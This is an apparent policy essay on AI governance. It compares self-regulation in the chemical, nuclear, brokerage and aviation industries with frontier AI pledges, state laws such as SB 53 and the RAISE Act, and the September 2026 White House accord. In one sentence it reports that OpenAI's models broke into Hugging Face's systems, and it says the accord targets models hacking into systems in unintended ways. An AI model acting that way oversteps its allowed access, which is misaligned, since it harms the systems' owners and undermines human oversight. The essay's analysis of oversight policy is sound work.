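The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, asked companies to adopt more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year.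 A director of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. American law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total they expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

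Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They found no benefit from membership in either test. The industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that the programme did nothing to cause.

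Later research found more mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data up to 2001 and statistical methods designed to account for the kinds of company that join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), however, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

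A plausible explanation for the split is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and makes the news, while few people notice a routine release. King and Lenox argue that the industry was protecting its reputation, and it could do that by changing perceptions as well as by polluting less. If AI developers respond to the same incentives, voluntary programmes may do more to prevent embarrassing failures than to reduce dangers that outsiders cannot see.

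From 2005, the programme required companies to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at the 821 plants studied. Auditing whether a company follows its own procedures may achieve little if those procedures don't require better results.

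### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island put every nuclear utility's future at risk. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), named for this shared danger, Rees described the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. Teams of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why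 at the meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also raised a utility's insurance premiums. INPO's inspectors reported employees sleeping on the job at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the utility's response did not satisfy INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to close plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular problems. No outside tester is publicly known to have caused a similar delay to a major AI model.

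By 2011 the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and its rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Researchers can't easily tell how much of this to credit to INPO, because every American nuclear operator belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned its impartiality because the industry funds it.

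INPO keeps its grades from the public. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), INPO argues that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could misuse its reports. This resembles the argument for keeping AI developers cooperative. The industry's willingness to lend engineers is another benefit of cooperation. But the NRC inspects the plants itself, and INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules. A utility also needs a federal licence to run a reactor. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and suggest that INPO may have succeeded because of the regulator.

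### Stockbrokers who have to join

Congress authorised self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938, and one such association, FINRA, took its present form in 2007. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it, so an expelled firm usually has to stop that trading. FINRA can also fine firms and bar individuals. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for giving them false or misleading information. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties.

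These powers have not eliminated misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), studied American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. The figures can't show how much worse brokers would have behaved without FINRA. But the researchers could do the study because the industry has to disclose customer complaints and disciplinary records.

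The SEC also tried a much weaker arrangement. In 2004, lacking full authority from Congress over large investment banks, it began a voluntary programme that left them to assess their own risks. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger from mortgage investments. The banks could withdraw from the programme, whereas FINRA's members could not leave without giving up business. *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies could help govern AI but should have only a narrow role.

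### Boeing's knowledge and the 737 MAX

The FAA had much stronger powers than any AI regulator has today, since no airliner can carry passengers without its approval. But it did not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf while Boeing still paid and managed them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

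The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing later extended the software to low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement of more than $2.5 billion with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about this change. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing everyone aboard.

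The threat of a very expensive penalty did not prevent the crashes, partly because the officials who could have required more training did not know what the software did. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which Boeing employees act on its behalf and by creating penalties for managers who interfere with them.

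Frontier AI has a similar shortage of independent expertise. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, under the kind of pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. METR caught Anthropic's understatement only because it could read the private report. The Boeing case is therefore a reason to give testers deep access, which supporters of engagement want, but also to use testers whose careers do not depend on the developer.

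### Penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained how persuasion and punishment can support each other. A regulator that punishes first makes well-meaning companies resentful and less open, while one that can only persuade invites cynical companies to take advantage of it. They recommended starting with persuasion and moving to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence if a company keeps refusing to comply. A regulator that can impose severe penalties should rarely have to use them. Once the company complies, the regulator should become cooperative again.

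Intermediate penalties are important because officials may hesitate to impose a drastic one. Suppose that breaking a safety promise saves a developer $150 million, and the only penalty is a ban that would cost it $10 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a ban, it expects to lose $100 million, so it breaks the promise. If it instead faces a 50 per cent chance of a $500 million fine, it expects to lose $250 million, so it keeps the promise.

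Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the law punishes violations. California's SB 53 comes fairly close, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a developer's framework first. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in negotiations, to guard against regulatory capture. METR sees some comparable information at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic allows it.

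### The same conditions in frontier AI

These cases suggest, as does the bargaining model of voluntary agreements, that companies cooperate more when refusing would leave them worse off. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which describes King's research, similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and on impartial checks.

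The White House accord of September 2026 provides little of either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. But the accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies may define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, and sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Responsible Care's experience with certification suggests that the audits will need to test whether models are safe, not just whether companies have the promised controls.

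The American government has severe powers over AI developers and used some of them against Anthropic in 2026. But it wasn't punishing a broken safety commitment, so its actions gave other developers little reason to keep theirs. Europe comes closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, because the European Commission can ask for information, then impose fines, and finally order a model off the market. But its unit has only 36 staff, while INPO has about 375 for 22 member companies.

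Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange in AI than in nuclear power. American nuclear plants used a few well-known designs, and utilities had little to lose by showing them to one another. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted that oil companies might refuse to expose proprietary technology to their rivals, and AI developers have at least as much reason to worry. Competition law is another obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, it often limits the penalties an industry association can impose on its members. Such limits could weaken the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch without government oversight.

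It is less clear whether AI developers share a common fate. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear utilities. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why this shared risk may not be enough to make companies take precautions. If the whole industry suffers for one company's failure, each company can save money by leaving the precautions to others. Nuclear utilities limited this temptation by bringing every American operator into INPO and tying membership to insurance. Six companies signed the White House accord, but a developer that doesn't sign can still sell its models.

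## Whether voluntary commitments lead to law or replace it

Only a law can bind a developer that refuses to sign a pledge. The engagement argument therefore depends heavily on its fifth premise, that modest voluntary measures make stricter law more likely, or at least no less likely. Many critics believe they make it less likely. By December 2026 two American states had enacted frontier safety laws, Congress had enacted none, and companies were still making new pledges, so both views can be checked against some history.

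### What each view predicts

If voluntary commitments lead to law, companies first find out which safety practices work, and legislators then make those practices the legal minimum for every company. Opponents also find it harder to call a rule impossible when several companies already do what it requires.

Voluntary commitments could replace law by reassuring the public and causing legislators to lose interest in a problem that seems to be under control. Existing practice then becomes the most that regulation can require, since anything stricter looks extreme, and lobbyists can argue that a bill would duplicate what companies already do. A company that understands this may make a pledge in order to weaken a bill, as economic models of pollution agreements predict.

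On either view, the first law should resemble what companies already do, so the resemblance can't show which view is right.

| Evidence | If commitments lead to law | If commitments replace law |
|---|---|---|
| Bills pending when companies make a pledge | Sponsors cite the pledge as proof that the bill is workable | Opponents cite the pledge as proof that the bill is unnecessary |
| Later laws | They demand more than companies already do | They stop at existing practice |
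| Signers' lobbying | Signers accept laws that hold them to their promises | Signers seek exemptions from such laws |
| Public demand for law | It continues or grows | It fades |

Both effects could also occur at once. A pledge might help a bill through one legislature while giving another an excuse to do nothing.

### From the 2023 pledges to an executive order

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which both they and the Biden administration presented as interim measures until laws were in place. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

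Executive Order 14110 followed in October. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any developer had used by then. Developers of such models had to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their red-teaming had found. The companies had promised in July to protect weights and red-team their models, so the order required reports on work they had already volunteered to do. It did not require a model to pass any test.

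This is a case of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty, but the pledges may not have caused it, because officials were already drafting the order when the companies made them. The duty was also easy to undo. Congress had never voted on it, so President Trump could end it by revoking the order, which he did in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but had not finalised that rule by the time the order was revoked.

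### Safety frameworks in state law

The link between voluntary pledges and law is clearer in California. In the findings that introduce SB 53, legislators wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. They cited a voluntary practice as a reason to legislate, as Christiano and Karnofsky had hoped in 2023.

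SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework and also "implement" and "comply with" it. The framework has to describe how the company deals with a list of subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
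- the safeguards it applies, and how it judges whether they are adequate
- its use of outside evaluators
- its protection of unreleased weights
- the risks from using a model inside the company

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't define how capable a model must be before the developer has to act. One company could set its threshold at a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, another could set it at a model that designs a new pathogen unaided, and both could comply. The law also doesn't require a developer to stop at its own threshold, unless the developer has committed to stopping in its framework.

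A company can also choose which of its promises the state can enforce. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. The law would have let Anthropic change the compliance framework too, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

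Enforcement gives disputes over a framework's wording legal consequences. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework, which OpenAI denied. California's attorney general could now take the company to court over such an allegation, which a year earlier could have damaged only its reputation. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is modest, at 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the full duties cover, but a company's lawyers will probably read its framework more carefully than before and may advise making it vaguer.

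SB 53 went beyond existing practice. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about those dangers. These additions suggest that voluntary practice does not set a strict limit on what the law can require. But none of them lets an official keep a dangerous model off the market.

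New York's legislature tried to go further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies had made similar promises in their frameworks, but under the act a court could have judged the risk for itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

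| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The change fits the prediction that laws go little further than existing practice. But by then the most important existing practice was California's law, and the governor was also under pressure from industry and from a president who wanted states to stop regulating AI. It would be hard to show that voluntary commitments led to the ban's removal, though they did supply the model for the remaining provisions.

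### Trading access for relief from state law

OpenAI proposed a much more direct exchange in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It suggested a voluntary partnership in which companies would share knowledge and access to models with the federal government and get relief from state regulation in return. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills state legislators had already introduced that year, and argued that a patchwork of burdensome state laws would help China.

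Supporters of engagement see access as a step towards good laws. Under OpenAI's proposal, however, companies could offer access in exchange for fewer laws. A federal tester might well learn more under such a deal than California does from published frameworks. But if a company later withdrew, the state would no longer have a law to fall back on.

In August 2025, during the debate over SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. California enacted SB 53 the next month without that general exemption. OpenAI's request is the best-documented case of a frontier developer offering voluntary commitments as a substitute for a specific legal duty.

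Members of Congress were meanwhile pursuing federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate version, states that kept regulating AI would lose their share of $500 million in grants, according to Senator Ted Cruz's office, as cited in Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). The pause covered laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", though Cruz maintained that general laws, such as consumer protection laws, would still apply.

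The proposed pause on state AI laws included no federal safety standard, so it would have left voluntary commitments as almost the only specific rules on frontier models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Two years of pledges had evidently not persuaded senators that states could safely refrain from regulating AI, although many were thinking mainly of children's safety, artists' rights or the powers of the states.

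Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed late that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

Federal preemption can replace state laws with binding rules instead of a pledge. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws but also given developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone who wants strict rules might reasonably give up SB 53 for that. Giving it up for a voluntary partnership would be much worse, because the states would lose their power to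 regulate and the federal government would gain no power over a developer that stopped cooperating.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made commitments at the White House in 2023, did not sign.

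As Duball describes the text, the companies made four commitments:

1. To adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. To give the staff responsible for oversight enough power to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
3. To have outsiders assess the company.
4. To have an independent committee of the board review reports on how the controls are progressing.

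The commitment on staff addresses a real problem. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. But the accord lets OpenAI decide how much power is enough.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

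| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

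Outsiders will be able to check some of these commitments, which is an improvement on the September text, but a company can meet most of them without making a model any safer. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait a year for the audit, because, as Stan notes, auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item commits a company only to "aim" for a meeting.

The new deadlines do not resolve the objection that Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had raised for Brookings about companies defining their own oversight, because each company still chooses its auditor and writes its minimum standards. Londono, who welcomed the accord for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The two largely agree about what the accord does but disagree about whether self-regulation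 is a good end result.

The accord does go beyond state law on outside audits. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside evaluators but not to hire any. If California or Congress later made such audits compulsory and cited the accord, that would be good evidence that the accord had led to law. SB 53 might already make parts of the accord enforceable, because a developer that wrote the new auditor or board committee into its California framework would have to comply with that framework.

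Federal enforcement looks less likely. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include companies that make false public promises about safety. But Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### Whether the accord displaced a bill

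Some politicians' remarks that day closely fit the view that voluntary commitments replace law. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Johnson also said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.

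On the same Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. One Republican objection blocked the bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) cites Warner's office as saying that Cruz objected.

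It is tempting to conclude that the accord killed the bill, but the order of events makes that doubtful. Cruz had led the effort to pause state AI laws a year earlier, so he hardly needed the accord as a reason to object. The wider effort in Congress was also failing before the executives arrived:

- On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described an elusive consensus and a president who remained opposed to regulation.
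- On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the November midterm elections had essentially gone.
- On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

The accord may still have made it easier to do nothing, because Trump could oppose a law and point to the accord as what he had done instead. Companies had a motive to help him. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) found industry leaders bracing for a Congress under Democratic control. The bargaining models would predict that companies that want to weaken future bills will make a pledge shortly before a less friendly legislature arrives.

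However, executives had been publicly asking for regulation that same month, and politicians had resisted it, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. Executives risked little by making these statements while a law was unlikely, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies would accept. Still, they make it harder to argue that the companies talked an otherwise willing government out of legislating.

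The accord also didn't calm demand for regulation for long. About a week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Voluntary testing had provoked a similar reaction in the summer, when five Democratic senators sent a letter questioning the administration's unclear standards for judging new models, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office.

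Most of the people who kept demanding a law already wanted one before the accord. If the accord reduced demand for a law, the change would appear among legislators and voters with little interest in the subject, but nobody appears to have measured their opinions before and after it.

### New pledges and new bills

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, three years after the Bletchley summit. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The pledge was weaker in some respects than the earlier Seoul commitments,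 which required each company to set its own thresholds by a certain date. If each round of pledges led toward stricter rules, one would expect the promises to become more specific.

American legislators were moving in the other direction. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

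| Proposal | What it borrows from voluntary practice | Where it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Testing before release | A developer would need approval to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluators working inside companies, as METR's do at Anthropic | Developers would be liable for their models' unintended acts against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

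The SAFE AI Act is the most interesting of these for the engagement argument. Before 2026, hardly anyone knew from experience what an evaluator inside a frontier developer would do. Legislators now have an example in METR's work at Anthropic, where the company could redact most of the important evidence. A law could fix that problem by giving evaluators rights that no company has volunteered. Karnofsky imagined a similar path from practice to law.

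The proposals also show that voluntary practice has not limited what legislators are willing to suggest, though it may limit what they can pass. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both stayed fairly close to what leading companies already did, while the measures that went furthest beyond it, such as New York's ban on unreasonable risk, did not become law. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer in December, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

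### The law that might have passed

Whether the pledges helped depends on which laws would have passed if companies had promised nothing in 2023, and nobody can observe that.

The lack of a federal law is only weak evidence that voluntary commitments replace legislation. Suppose that without any pledges Congress had a 5 per cent chance each year of passing a law on frontier safety. The chance of no law after three years would be about 86 per cent, or about 93 per cent if pledges halved the yearly chance. Congress would most likely have passed nothing either way, so its inaction does little to show whether pledges mattered. It would be stronger evidence if a law had been likely. With a yearly chance of 40 per cent, the chance of no law after three years would be about 22 per cent without pledges and about 51 per cent if pledges halved the yearly chance. Congress debated a general privacy law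 for many years without passing one, which suggests that 5 per cent is the more realistic figure.

Laws that passed are also hard to interpret as evidence. California's legislators cited voluntary frameworks in SB 53, but they may have settled for a transparency law more because SB 1047, which they had passed the year before, was vetoed than because of any pledge. Without the frameworks, they might have passed nothing in 2025, or something stricter because they had no convenient model to copy.

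Pledges could also make a modest law more likely and a strict one less likely. Suppose that without pledges there is a 10 per cent chance of a strict law, which would halve the risk of catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance of a modest one, which would cut it by 15 per cent. The average reduction in risk is 8 per cent. If pledges change those chances to 5 and 50 per cent, the average reduction rises to 10 per cent. That is an improvement if risk falls gradually as laws get stricter, but not if only a strict law would prevent disaster, because the chance of one has halved. SB 53 supports the fifth premise, which is about stricter law, only if a modest law makes a strict one easier to pass later.

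### Comparing jurisdictions

Governments have taken different paths with largely the same companies, which allows some comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Voluntary commitments | Binding law on frontier safety by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A code of practice, written after the law | AI Act |
| South Korea | Co-hosted the Seoul summit, where Samsung and Naver signed | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 |
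| United Kingdom | Hosted the Bletchley summit; companies give AISI access | None |
| United States, federal | The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord | None |
| California | The same companies' commitments | SB 53 |
| New York | The same companies' commitments | RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any of the pledges in this table, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating it. A government can therefore pass a law without waiting for companies to volunteer, though the experts who later wrote the EU's code could draw on companies' safety frameworks. Pledges also do not lead to law automatically. In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but two years later the government was still defending voluntary testing.

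The most useful comparison is between California and Congress. Legislators in both places knew about the same companies' pledges, but only California passed a law. Something other than the pledges must explain the difference, most obviously which party was in control and how many people could block a bill. If pledges do affect legislation, politics can evidently outweigh that effect, whether the pledges make a law more likely or less likely.

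But this comparison can't show whether the pledges made a law more or less likely in both places. Every American state was exposed to the 2023 commitments on the same day, so no unaffected state exists to compare with the others. The jurisdictions also influence one another. California acted partly because Congress had not, and developers that already had to satisfy the EU had less reason to fight a milder California law.

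Comparing subjects within one country avoids some of these problems. If pledges replace law, legislators should be less active on subjects that the pledges cover. Duball observes that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, neither of which was the main concern of the 2023 commitments, and far fewer states have passed laws on catastrophic risk. The replacement view predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it if legislators respond to harms their constituents have already experienced, such as a chatbot's effect on a child. The marking of AI-generated images and sound points the other way, because companies promised it in 2023 and a California law signed the following year required it of large providers. But voters were already worried about faked images, so legislators had a reason to act regardless of the pledges.
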